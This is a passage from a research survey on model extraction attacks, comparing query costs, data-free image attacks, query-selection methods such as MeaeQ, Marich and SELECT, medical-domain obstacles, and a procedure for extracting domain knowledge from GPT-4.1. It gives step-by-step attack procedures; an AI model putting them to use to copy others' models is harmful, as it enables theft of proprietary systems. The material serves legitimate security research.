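Shafran and colleagues' estimate of the share of random MNLI queries that fall in-distribution depends on the softmax temperature. It is 45% at the normal temperature but only 0.01% at a different one. If the lower figure were right, random text would be almost useless to an attacker.

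If 0.01% of random queries are useful, an attacker needs about 393 million of them to get as many useful examples as there are in a tenth of MNLI's training set. If 45% are useful, the attacker needs about 87,000. At the price Krishna and colleagues estimated for MNLI queries, roughly a tenth of a cent each, the larger number would cost about $388,000 and the smaller about $86.

The lower rate is also hard to reconcile with Krishna and colleagues' MNLI copy, which was 76.3% accurate after 392,702 random-word queries. At the lower rate, only about 39 of those queries would have been useful. Even with pairing rules that imitated MNLI, a classifier could hardly have learned a three-way task that well from 39 examples, so the copy must have learned something from queries far from the victim's data.

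### What an attacker saves

Shafran and colleagues also compare the price of queries with the price of human labels. For an attacker who could buy the labels elsewhere, the highest query price worth paying is

break-even price = cost of human labels ÷ number of queries

In their example, the human labels cost $2,400 at Amazon's labelling prices. An attack that needs 20 million synthetic queries breaks even at $0.00012 per query, while one that needs 3,000 real inputs breaks even at $0.80. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, image services in 2023 usually charged around $0.001 per query for the first million, with discounts after that. Without discounts, the 20 million queries would cost $20,000, more than eight times the price of the human labels, and the 3,000 queries would cost $3.

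The attack appears to cost only $3 because the calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining the real inputs. If each input cost $5 to collect, the attacker would spend $15,000 before sending any queries. Collecting the inputs would cost the same if people supplied the labels.

Many real inputs cost almost nothing, though. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) describes copying a service that recognises unsuitable pictures. The copy matched the service's answers 95.1% of the time, on a budget of $2.16. The queries came from an unlabelled image collection chosen as a stand-in for the victim's data. Attackers who want to copy a classifier of product reviews or common objects can usually find suitable inputs online too.

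Jagielski and colleagues consider it natural for a thief to have unlabelled data, because the thief steals the model to label that data without paying for each query. Such data resembles the inputs on which the thief will use the copy, but not necessarily the victim's training data. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, those inputs and the training data come from the same dataset, so the results can't show which of the two the attacker's data needs to resemble. Xu and colleagues' experiments with financial sentences suggest that resemblance to the copy's inputs is more important, since those copies outperformed a victim trained on film reviews.

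The argument is also weaker for victims that produce more than a class label, which Shafran and colleagues did not study. For some tasks the labels are the most valuable part of the data, as with the Nepali translations that Wallace and colleagues obtained from Google. Calling such a victim a labelling oracle understates the theft.

### Attacks that start without images

Data-free attacks use no real inputs, which seems to contradict the claim that attackers need in-distribution data. Researchers have developed these attacks mainly for image classifiers. The usual method trains a surrogate together with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker sends the images to the victim, trains the surrogate to match the victim's answers, and adjusts the generator to make images for which the surrogate and victim give different answers. Because the attacker can't look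 inside the victim, working out how to adjust the generator takes further queries with slightly altered images.

The generator starts by producing noise, so the attacker wastes many queries before the images become informative. These attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers commonly use millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues list one that used 20 million queries, received hard labels and produced a copy with 78.7% accuracy. Another reached 87.9% with 8 million.

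Their own data-free attack, which used generated pictures (see the table above), reached 78.5% with 10,000 well-chosen queries, a fifth of the number of images in the victim's training set (50,000). At $0.001 per query, the attack would cost $10. For tasks of this kind, then, an attacker without real data does not need to send millions of queries, and the objection that the attack costs too much does not hold.

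The attacker still knew a great deal about the data. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that had already learned what cats and trucks look like, and the prompts named the victim's classes. To vary the bird pictures, the researchers asked for about 30 kinds of bird, from cassowaries to nuthatches. They warn that such subcategories could mislead the surrogate if the attacker does not know which ones appear in the victim's data.

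Pretraining gave the attacker more knowledge. With 10,000 randomly selected generated pictures, the pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate was 73.7% accurate, while a smaller network without pretraining reached 43.0%. The networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. In their guide to evaluating attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues count pretrained models as attacker knowledge because the pretraining data may resemble the victim's, and they say earlier work overlooked this.

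Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, measured how much an attacker can achieve knowing only the class names. They generated 200,000 pictures with prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and trained a surrogate to predict the class from the picture. The surrogate was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before they sent the victim any queries. Adding the victim's hard labels for 5,000 pictures raised its accuracy only to about 81.5%, while soft labels raised it to 88.8%. The victim was 93.9% accurate.

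Hard labels may have added so little because the attacker already knew most of them. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, the victim assigned 91.4% of generated pictures to the class named in the prompt. Soft labels also give the victim's probabilities for the other classes. Shafran and colleagues' finding that soft and hard labels are almost equally useful for in-distribution data therefore doesn't seem to extend to generated pictures.

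For these attacks, the attacker needs general knowledge of what the victim's classes look like, rather than knowledge of the victim's particular dataset. Public image generators easily provide that for classes such as cats and trucks, so keeping the training images secret does little to protect the owner. But a generator helps only with subjects it was trained on, and the attacker has to know what to ask for.

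An attacker without real data also has trouble judging how good the copy is, because the images available for testing may be easier or harder than the real task. After 10,000 randomly selected generated queries, Oliynyk and colleagues' surrogate agreed with the victim on 92.4% of held-out generated images, which were easier, but on only 73.4% of real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10 queries, agreement was 74.1% on held-out CINIC-10 images, which were harder, and 84.7% on CIFAR-10.

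### When more queries make up for less knowledge

Prior knowledge helps most when the attacker can make few queries. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) compared three attackers: one trained an image generator from scratch, one used ImageNet photographs, and one used Stable Diffusion to search for informative pictures. The victims returned hard labels, and the table shows how often each copied model agreed with its victim on STL-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

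| Source of pictures | STL-10, 2,000 queries | STL-10, 100,000 queries | CIFAR-100, 2,000 queries | CIFAR-100, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained from scratch | 12.4% | 79.4% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 41.5% | 81.2% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 45.2% | 80.8% | 20.0% | 59.4% |

On STL-10, the untrained generator began about 33 points behind Stable Diffusion but was within two points of it at 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, it was still 19 points behind. More queries can therefore make up for missing knowledge, but a complicated task requires more of them than a simple one. The victims had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made ImageNet photographs unusually good queries.

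The figures for the untrained generator are doubtful. Shi and colleagues also tested this method on a CIFAR-100 classifier and report an accuracy of about 1%, no better than guessing, after 150,000 hard-label queries. Thesia and Suthar report 40% agreement after 100,000. The conflict might be due to differences in the victims or training settings, but it makes the size of any improvement over the older method uncertain.

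*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that data-free extraction has spread beyond images to recommender systems, and that some methods generate prompts for text and multimodal models. All the detailed measurements above concern image classifiers. In an equivalent attack on the review classifier, a chatbot would write the reviews, and the attack's success would depend on how closely they resembled what customers write.

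### Some in-distribution inputs teach more than others

Even an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data may benefit from choosing carefully which samples to use. In *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024) ranked training images by their Shapley value, the average amount an image adds to a model's accuracy when it joins different subsets of the other images. Computing this exactly requires training a model on every possible subset, so they approximated it with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

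They then copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.15% accurate. With 1,000 queries, a copy trained on the highest-ranked images was 53.77% accurate, and one trained on the lowest-ranked was 33.29% accurate. The two groups had a similar balance of classes, so missing classes don't explain the gap. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the accuracies were 19.25% and 9.25%.

Wen and colleagues found the 20-point gap by comparing the best images with the worst. An attacker who would otherwise choose at random would gain less from picking the best images, since a random selection would not contain only poor examples. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that selection matters less than access to the data.

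Ranking the images also takes prior knowledge, because calculating Shapley values requires labelled examples of the task. A small in-distribution sample can still help an attacker choose which images to send from a larger collection. Values estimated from 2% of CIFAR-10's training data, or 1,000 images, had a correlation of 0.81 with those calculated from the full set, and with 5% the correlation was 0.90.

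Wen and colleagues also queried the CIFAR-10 victim with photographs of celebrities' faces and with TinyImageNet pictures, ranking the images in each set by their importance for that set's own task. High-ranked images no longer had an advantage, and produced copies about as accurate as those from low-ranked images. An attacker can't rely on a ranking made for another task, and has to judge outside data by how useful it is for copying this particular victim. Wen and colleagues did not test language models, for which they expected the method to require too much computation.

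## Selecting useful queries from a large public corpus

An attacker with no in-distribution text may still have a large corpus that contains similar text. The attacker can search it with a model on their own computer, without querying the victim, and so can examine a million sentences but send the victim only a few hundred.

The coverage bound shows how much such a search could help. In the mixed collection where 2% of the text resembled the electronics shop's comments, C was 50 and the bound guaranteed nothing. Suppose that collection holds a million texts, and a filter keeps 90% of the shop-like texts and 1% of the others. That leaves 27,800 texts, of which 18,000 (65%) are shop-like. If the filter drops shop-like texts at random, C falls to about 1.5, and 4% disagreement on the selected queries gives a bound of 6%.

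If the lost tenth consists of all the questions about delivery, u is 10% and the bound rises to about 16%. The bound is the same if the corpus never contained such questions. Selection changes how often the attacker sends each kind of text, but it cannot add text that the corpus lacks.

### Pool-based active learning

Active learning is a family of methods for choosing which examples to label when labels are expensive. In the pool-based version, the learner starts with a large collection of unlabelled examples and repeatedly picks a batch from it to label. Pal and colleagues used this method to choose queries from their 89,000 Wikipedia sentences. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack runs as follows.

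1. Send the victim 6,000 random sentences. Keep 4,000 of the answers for checking progress, and train a first surrogate on the other 2,000.
2. Run the surrogate on every sentence not yet sent.
3. Use its outputs to choose 1,400 sentences, send them to the victim, and retrain the surrogate on all the training answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten batches have used up the budget.

Pal and colleagues tried two rules for step 3 on text. The uncertainty rule picks the sentences with the highest entropy, −Σ q_k ln q_k, where q_k is the surrogate's probability for label k. A sentence that the surrogate rates 62% negative and 38% positive has an entropy of 0.66, while one it rates 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, so the attacker sends the first. The K-center rule spreads the queries out by adding one sentence at a time, always the one whose probabilities are furthest from those of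 the nearest sentence already chosen.

The table shows agreement on held-out items from the victim's own dataset, with 30,000 queries except in the last column.

| Victim's task | Random | Uncertainty | K-center | All 89,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 84.2% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Question types | 60.4% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 77.8% |

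The better rule gained between half and two-thirds of what the attacker would have gained by sending the whole corpus. The largest gain, on questions, is the least certain because that test had only 500 items and, when queries were chosen at random, agreement fell from 64.4% to 60.4% as the budget rose from 25,000 to 30,000.

Scanning the whole pool before every batch is slow when the corpus is very large. *LLM on a Budget* (2025), which concerns ordinary distillation from a large language model into a small classifier, describes a faster procedure. It draws one text at random, calculates the small model's uncertainty about it, and sends it for labelling with a probability based on that uncertainty.

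Both rules from Pal and colleagues depend on the surrogate, which has learned little about the task in the early rounds. It may be uncertain about a sentence because the sentence lies near the victim's decision boundary or because it is unrelated to the task. Neither rule uses information about the victim's real inputs.

### MeaeQ

An attacker usually knows what the service is for. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) use that knowledge to search Wikipedia for relevant sentences. They had found that random sentences gave badly unbalanced labels. With a hate speech detector, one label outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1.

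The method first filters the corpus for relevance with a language model trained on MNLI. The model takes each Wikipedia sentence as the premise and a description of the task, such as "This is a movie review", as the hypothesis. The attacker keeps the sentence if the model gives at least a 95% probability that the description follows from it. This zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples of the victim's task.

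The attacker then removes near-duplicates. A network converts the remaining sentences into embeddings, and k-means clustering sorts them into as many groups as the attacker has queries. The attacker sends only the sentence closest to the centre of each group.

The filter mostly selects sentences about the task that are not quite examples of it. For the film review classifiers, it selected encyclopaedia sentences reporting that a critic had praised or panned a film, and for the hate speech detector, descriptions of racists and antisemites. These sentences share vocabulary with the victim's data but differ in style.

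Dai and colleagues attacked four BERT-base victims that returned hard labels: a hate speech detector trained on forum posts, two sentiment classifiers (SST-2 and IMDB), and the AG News topic classifier. The surrogates were also BERT-base. The budgets were very small, from 0.1x to 0.3x for hate speech, whose dataset has only 1,914 examples, and from 0.003x to 0.008x for the others. The baselines were random Wikipedia sentences sent all at once, random sentences sent in rounds, and Pal and colleagues' uncertainty rule. The table gives average agreement over ten runs at the smallest and largest of the three main budgets.

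| Victim | Queries | Random | Random, in rounds | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 44.3% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 51.0% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8% | 73.9% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 59.8% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 81.1% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
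| AG News | 960 | 82.3% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

With 191 random sentences, the copy of the hate speech detector was 50.0% accurate in every run, so it had probably learned to give the same answer to every input. MeaeQ's lead over the best baseline was 22.6 points with 191 queries but only 2.3 points with 574, because by then the uncertainty rule had also selected useful sentences. On AG News, MeaeQ led by about one point. Dai and colleagues attribute this small lead to Wikipedia's similarity to news, which makes even a random sample fairly relevant.

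They also removed each stage in turn on SST-2. The relevance filter helped at every budget they tried, while the benefit of clustering shrank as the number of queries grew. This follows from the method, since clustering chooses which of the filtered sentences to send, and an attacker with a large enough budget can send them all.

Another test used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), instructed to detect hate speech, as the victim. With about 1,531 queries, a RoBERTa-Large surrogate agreed with the victim on 85.4% of test items when the queries were selected with MeaeQ, 76.6% when they were selected with the uncertainty rule, and 59.8% when they were random sentences. These figures are the best of ten runs, and an attacker without test data could not tell which run was best.

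The attacks on general-purpose models in recent comparisons make little use of this kind of selection. Of the six attacks that Liu and colleagues compared, four take the first 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries from a fixed pool of 100,000, and a fifth puts queries from the pool into templates. The sixth composes its queries during the attack. *MapSteal* (2026) describes another attack that builds new questions from the victim's answers.

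### Better selection against a better corpus

Dai and colleagues' IMDB experiments allow a direct comparison between well-chosen queries from Wikipedia and random queries from more suitable text, either SST-2's review sentences or IMDB's own training text.

| Corpus and method | 120 queries | 200 queries | 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 53.4% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| Wikipedia, uncertainty | 56.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
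| Wikipedia, MeaeQ | 65.3% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| SST-2, random | 70.8% | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| IMDB, random | 75.5% | 80.0% | 84.7% |

Replacing Wikipedia with IMDB text raised agreement by 20 to 22 points. Using MeaeQ to select Wikipedia text raised it by 12 to 17 points, 54% to 78% of that gain. At the two larger budgets, the text MeaeQ selected also did slightly better than random sentences from real film reviews, although results varied by several points between runs.

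The result partly supports Shafran and colleagues, who argue that access to data matters more than the policy for choosing queries. Randomly chosen IMDB text did best at every query budget. But MeaeQ, using only Wikipedia and a one-line description of the task, came closer to it than one would expect from their argument. MeaeQ's relevance filter works by making the queries more similar to the victim's data, so selection and similarity are not really competing explanations here.

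### Marich

MeaeQ chooses all its queries before sending any. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) uses the victim's answers to choose later queries, as Pal and colleagues did, but starts from a stricter definition of a good copy.

Instead of agreement, Karmakar and Basu ask for distributional equivalence, which means that the two models give every combination of query and label the same probability, whatever source the queries come from. They write this as

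D(Pr(f_T(Q), Q) ‖ Pr(f_E(Q), Q)) = 0 for every query distribution,

where Q is a random query, f_T(Q) and f_E(Q) are the labels from the victim and the surrogate, and D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On the review about the zip, a surrogate that gives "negative" 90% has the same top answer as a victim that gives it 62%, but the two are not equivalent.

An attacker cannot check every possible source of queries, so Karmakar and Basu take one source at a time and state an upper bound on the difference:

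D_KL ≤ min over ω of { E_Q[ℓ(f_T(Q), f_E(Q))] − H(f_E(Q)) }

- **D_KL** is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between victim and surrogate. It averages ln(p/q) using the victim's probabilities p, where q is the surrogate's probability for the same label, and it is zero only when the two match.
- **E_Q** is the average over queries.
- **ℓ** is the cross-entropy, the penalty used to train the surrogate.
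- **H** is the entropy of the surrogate's answers.
- **ω** stands for the surrogate's weights, and the bound uses the weights that make the expression smallest.

The divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the victim's entropy, which for the zip review is 0.94 − 0.66 = 0.28. Karmakar and Basu replace the victim's entropy with the surrogate's to get an upper bound on the divergence, on the assumption that the surrogate's entropy is never larger. This assumption fails when the surrogate is less certain than the victim. If the victim gives "negative" 90% and the surrogate gives it 62%, the divergence is 0.20, but the supposed upper bound is −0.14. The bound is therefore better treated as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

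Marich looks for queries on which the surrogate is uncertain and queries on which the surrogate differs from the victim. After a random first batch, it applies three filters in each round.

1. **Uncertainty.** Run the surrogate on the remaining corpus and keep the texts with the highest entropy.
2. **Diversity.** For each of these texts, calculate how the surrogate's entropy would respond to small changes in the input. Cluster the texts by this response and keep the 80% closest to the cluster centres.
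3. **Disagreement.** The attacker does not yet know the victim's answers to these texts. Instead, find the earlier queries on which the surrogate still differs most from the victim, and keep the 80% of candidates that lie closest to them.

The attacker sends the remaining texts to the victim, adds the hard labels it returns to the training data and trains the surrogate further. The uncertainty filter runs first because it is the fastest to calculate. On 4,500 images, it took about 2 seconds, while the diversity filter took about 11 and the disagreement filter about 42.

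Karmakar and Basu ran only one attack on a text model. They used AG News to query a BERT model trained on BBC News, and the copy was also a BERT model. The victim was 98.65% accurate. With 474 queries, Marich's copy was 85.45% accurate, compared with 79.25% for the best competing method and about 76% for random selection. Another table lists 1,070 queries and accuracies of 87.01% for Marich and 76.41% for its best competitor. With 474 queries, the standard deviation between runs was 6 points for Marich and nearly 13 for the runner-up, so the 6-point lead is weak evidence that Marich is better.

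The choice of datasets also made the attack easier. Dai and colleagues object that using a labelled news dataset to copy a news classifier assumes the attacker knows about the victim's data. The experiment does not test whether Marich could find useful queries in a general corpus.

Karmakar and Basu report that, across all their attacks, the copies reached about 60% to 95% of the victim's accuracy with about 1,000 to 8,500 queries. Most of these attacks were on image classifiers. The 95% comes from a digit classifier and is based on the copy's accuracy of 86.8% given in the paper's text. The paper's tables instead give 81.1%, which is 89% of the victim's accuracy.

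Another comparison between selection and corpus uses the same classifier, a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits. The researchers queried it with either handwritten letters or colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Query images | Queries | Random: accuracy | Marich: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1,863 | 46.9% | 74.0% |
| Photographs | 959 | 69.2% | 81.1% |

Photographs produced better copies than letters did, with about half as many queries, even though letters look far more like digits. The victim was a simple logistic regression model, which gives each pixel its own weight. Photographs likely worked better because they vary in parts of the image that handwriting leaves blank, so they covered more of the model's inputs.

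### Selection with the victim's weights

An attacker who can see the model's weights has far more information to guide the search. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose developers publish the weights but keep the fine-tuning data secret. The attacker has the model from both before and after fine-tuning.

This experiment aims to find public text that could replace the hidden data in training another model. It is not model extraction, because the attacker already has the finished model and can run it without paying for queries. An attacker using an API sees only outputs and cannot compare the two sets of weights. The experiment is still useful because it tests how much selection can achieve with much better information than an API provides.

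Training on a text moves a model's weights in a particular direction, opposite to the gradient of the loss on that text. SELECT, a method by Morris and colleagues, looks for texts that would together move the old weights towards the new ones. It works in four steps.

1. Use the fine-tuned model to label every text in a public corpus.
2. Calculate how training on each labelled text would move the weights. To save computation, use only the model's last layer and compress the result to 4,096 numbers.
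3. Repeat the calculation at several points on a straight line between the old and new weights, since a text's effect changes during training.
4. Add texts one at a time, choosing each so that the *combined* movement points in the right direction.

Suppose fine-tuning raised two weights by the same amount. Text A would raise them by 3 and 1.5, text B is almost a copy of A, and text C would raise them by 0.5 and 2. Individually, A and B each match the direction of the fine-tuning change better than C does. But A and C together would raise both weights by 3.5, which matches that direction exactly, while A and B together would still raise the first weight about twice as much as the second.

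Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 10,000 examples of each task. The second task, DBpedia, is to sort factual descriptions into 14 categories. The researchers then selected 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them.

| Task | 1,000 random passages | 1,000 best individual matches | 1,000 chosen by SELECT | 10,000 real examples |
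|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Choosing the best individual matches worked worse than choosing at random, probably because the chosen texts were so alike. SELECT also worked for a text-generating model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on web documents. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 3.3 with random texts, 2.3 with SELECT and 2.0 with the real data.

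The selected texts were barely more similar to the hidden data than random ones. On AG News, the average embedding distance to the hidden data was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for the selected texts, although selection raised accuracy by 14 points. Selecting the passages most predictable to the model gave a slightly smaller distance, 1.06, but an accuracy of 63.0%, lower than with random passages. A general measure of similarity therefore captured little of what made the selected texts useful for training.

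Morris and colleagues then varied the corpus while still using SELECT to choose 1,000 texts. Each column below is a different source of public text.

| Task | Task's own dataset | Wikipedia | Web pages | Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.8% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 69.9% | 36.3% |
| DBpedia | 60.3% | 59.4% | 48.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% |
| IMDB | 75.6% | 64.8% | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

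On AG News, better selection from Wikipedia added 14 points, while replacing Wikipedia with AG News text added fewer than 3. On IMDB, the better corpus added slightly more than selection did (10.8 points compared with 8.6). Wikipedia contains plenty of text about politics, sport and business, but few passages in which someone gives an opinion of a film.

Selection works poorly when the corpus lacks the right text. Even with the victim's weights to guide its search, SELECT found so little about DBpedia's categories in the short film reviews that the resulting model was 11.3% accurate, compared with about 7% for guessing.

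## Specialised domains with little public text

Some victim models are trained on private text, such as patients' notes or companies' support tickets, and public corpora may contain nothing similar. If an attacker needs queries that resemble the victim's data to train a surrogate, these models should be hard to copy. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*. They point out that Krishna and colleagues could attack BERT models with public text similar to the victims' data, whereas medical data are hard to obtain and only part of a model's vocabulary is medically relevant.

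### Four obstacles

Scarce text can hinder an attacker in several ways, and each has a different remedy.

The attacker may not know the domain's vocabulary. A hospital note might read "afebrile, lungs CTA", meaning that the patient has no fever and the lungs sound clear. Someone without medical training would write this in plain English when imitating notes, so the surrogate would not be trained on the victim's responses to "afebrile" or "CTA". *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) lists CTA among the abbreviations that notes leave unexplained. The same letters can also stand for a scan of the blood vessels, so an attacker with a list of terms would still need examples of their use. According to *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020), note styles also differ between specialties, and "afebrile" is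 less common in some hospital systems than in others.

An attacker who knows the terms may still miss rare cases. Suppose the victim model suggests causes of chest pain. Queries about heart attacks and acid reflux may never include a tear in the aorta. Such a tear can look like a heart attack, but blood thinners can make it worse. If one emergency note in 10,000 describes a tear, 500 randomly chosen notes have about a 5% chance of including one. The attacker can ask about the condition deliberately only if they think of it. The gap would also be hard to notice, because a surrogate that got every one of these cases wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

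The third obstacle is that pretraining may not have given the surrogate the background it needs to learn from the victim's answers. For example, the victim might rate a patient as likely to return to hospital because their blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, has doubled. A surrogate that already connects creatinine with the kidneys could apply what it learns from this answer to a note that describes kidney failure in other words. A surrogate without that background might learn only that the word "creatinine" goes with high risk.

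*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared two networks of the same design, one pretrained on general web text and the other only on hospital notes. After fine-tuning, the network pretrained on hospital notes scored 71.0 F1 on questions about radiology reports, compared with 66.2 for the general one, and 85.5% compared with 81.8% on a medical version of MNLI. A general network 13.5 times larger scored 72.9 F1 and 86.9%, so greater size made up for the lack of pretraining on hospital notes.

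In a more recent comparison, larger size did not make up for a lack of specialised text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained models on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and 627 billion tokens from the internet. They then fine-tuned the models for hospital tasks such as predicting which patients would return within 30 days. The one-billion-parameter version outperformed fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size, improving AUROC by 3.64% to 6.75%. For the readmission task, AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who returned above one who did not. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five tasks, so pretraining on specialised text does not remove the need for labels, which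 a victim model could supply.

*ReMedi* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without fine-tuning. When asked directly which patients would die, the model predicted death for almost everyone, so it was right about 99.6% of the patients who died but only 0.8% of those who survived. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on this task from 49.3% to 71.3%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting returns to hospital from 62.8% to 49.8%.

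Other evidence suggests that a lack of medical background matters less. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found that general models tended to outperform medical ones on several tasks, especially question answering. *ClinicRealm* also challenges the common assumption that general models trail locally trained ones in predicting patients' outcomes. How much a lack of medical background hinders an attacker therefore depends on the task, and the attacker can reduce the problem by starting from a public medical model.

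Finally, the attacker may be unable to check how well the copy works. To measure how accurately it predicts returns to hospital, they would need discharge notes and a record of which patients came back. Measuring how often the copy agrees with the victim is easier, because the victim supplies the answers, but this still requires realistic notes.

Substitutes for the right test can give misleading results. In a comparison of medical models, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found that models with high scores on examination questions did not always score high on conversations about health. Another hospital's notes may also be a poor substitute. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability* describes a model that predicted how intensive-care patients at an academic medical centre would fare, and that worked better at another academic centre than at a local community hospital. *Generalization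 in Healthcare AI* (2024) tests fine-tuning on each hospital's own notes as a remedy for such differences, but an outside attacker does not have those notes.

Rare cases make checking even harder. If one note in 10,000 records an aortic tear, finding 100 tears for a test would take a million notes. Jiang and colleagues drew their whole benchmark from 668,331 notes.

### Documented and private domains

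Some highly specialised domains have a lot of public text. Textbooks, research abstracts and examination questions cover much of medicine, and many courts publish their judgments. An attacker can use this material to learn the field's terms, write queries and test the copied model.

Hospital notes and a firm's internal records are different because the text itself is private. A support ticket might read "Orion sync down again after Thursday's push, same as 4471". Nobody outside the firm would know what Orion is, what was pushed on Thursday or how the staff fixed ticket 4471. Public manuals for similar software would help with general vocabulary but not with these details.

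*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* contrasts the polished prose of PubMed, a public database of medical research, with hospital notes, which contain fragments, abbreviations and slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture". An attacker who uses PubMed abstracts to query a model trained on hospital notes therefore matches the subject of the victim's data but not its style.

Some hospital text is available to researchers under a licence. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes one such collection, MIMIC-III, which has 1,247,291 records from 46,520 patients. The licence limits where researchers may send the notes. According to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, until early 2023 OpenAI kept whatever users sent it as training data, so querying its models with MIMIC notes broke the agreement. A thief might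 ignore such terms, but would still need access to the notes.

Many medical models in the research literature were trained on text that outsiders can obtain. In *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 80 models for medical records. Most were trained on small clinical collections such as MIMIC-III or on broad public sources such as PubMed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this reliance on a few public collections to privacy concerns. Copying one of these models would give little evidence of how well an attack would work on a victim trained on a hospital's own notes.

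Few experiments have targeted victims trained on private text. Attacks on models trained on hospital notes have mostly aimed to expose patients' information. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models* tests whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was in the training data. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gives a model facts about a patient, such as age, occupation and number of children, has it write a clinical note, and checks whether the note reveals a sensitive diagnosis. No published experiment seems to have copied a text model trained on one hospital's private notes, or on a firm's internal records, by sending it public text.

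Researchers could closely approximate this setting with existing datasets. They could train a victim model on MIMIC-III, then query it with PubMed abstracts, notes from i2b2 (another licensed collection) and held-out MIMIC notes. Testing the copy made from each query set on a separate set of MIMIC notes would show how much accuracy falls with each step away from the victim's data.

The note-writing attack also suggests a way around the shortage of text. If the victim writes realistic hospital notes, an attacker can take terms and even whole queries from them, much as the victim in Liu and Moitra's theorem generates its own histories. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* measured leaks but not the notes' value as queries, so it is unknown how well this would work. It would not work on a victim that returns only a risk score.

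### Getting the vocabulary from the victim

*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that attackers need domain text. In its three-part method, the attacker begins with general prompts and takes the domain's vocabulary from the victim's answers.

1. **Find the terms.** The attacker sends a few open-ended prompts that contain no specialist words and runs a program that picks out names and concepts from the answers. It then asks the victim to list only the domain's own concepts and keeps the terms that reappear. Each term goes into four question templates, which ask what it is, what types it has, what it does and what it is part of. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, one question is "What is anaphylaxis in clinical medicine?"
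2. **Connect them.** The surrogate answers the same questions as the victim. Where the two answers differ widely in meaning, the attacker asks the victim to explain the surrogate's mistake, for example that anaphylaxis is not a chronic condition. If an answer from the victim covers several topics, the attacker splits it up and asks a follow-up question about each part.
3. **Choose the next question.** The attacker picks the question on which the surrogate's own answer has the highest perplexity, a sign that it is unsure. At regular intervals, the attacker groups recent answers by meaning and asks about the smallest group, so that the questions do not all cluster around a few topics.

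Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the victim and trained surrogates on 500 question-and-answer pairs. They may have called the victim more than 500 times, because their published procedure counts rounds, and a round can include a second request for an explanation.

Li and colleagues compared the method with two earlier ones that had domain text. Model Leeching sent 500 questions from public collections, covering medical examinations for one domain and economics and accounting for the other. EvoKD used the same questions but ordered them by the surrogate's uncertainty. The original EvoKD also writes new questions. Li and colleagues removed that feature to isolate the effect of ordering, so their version may be weaker.

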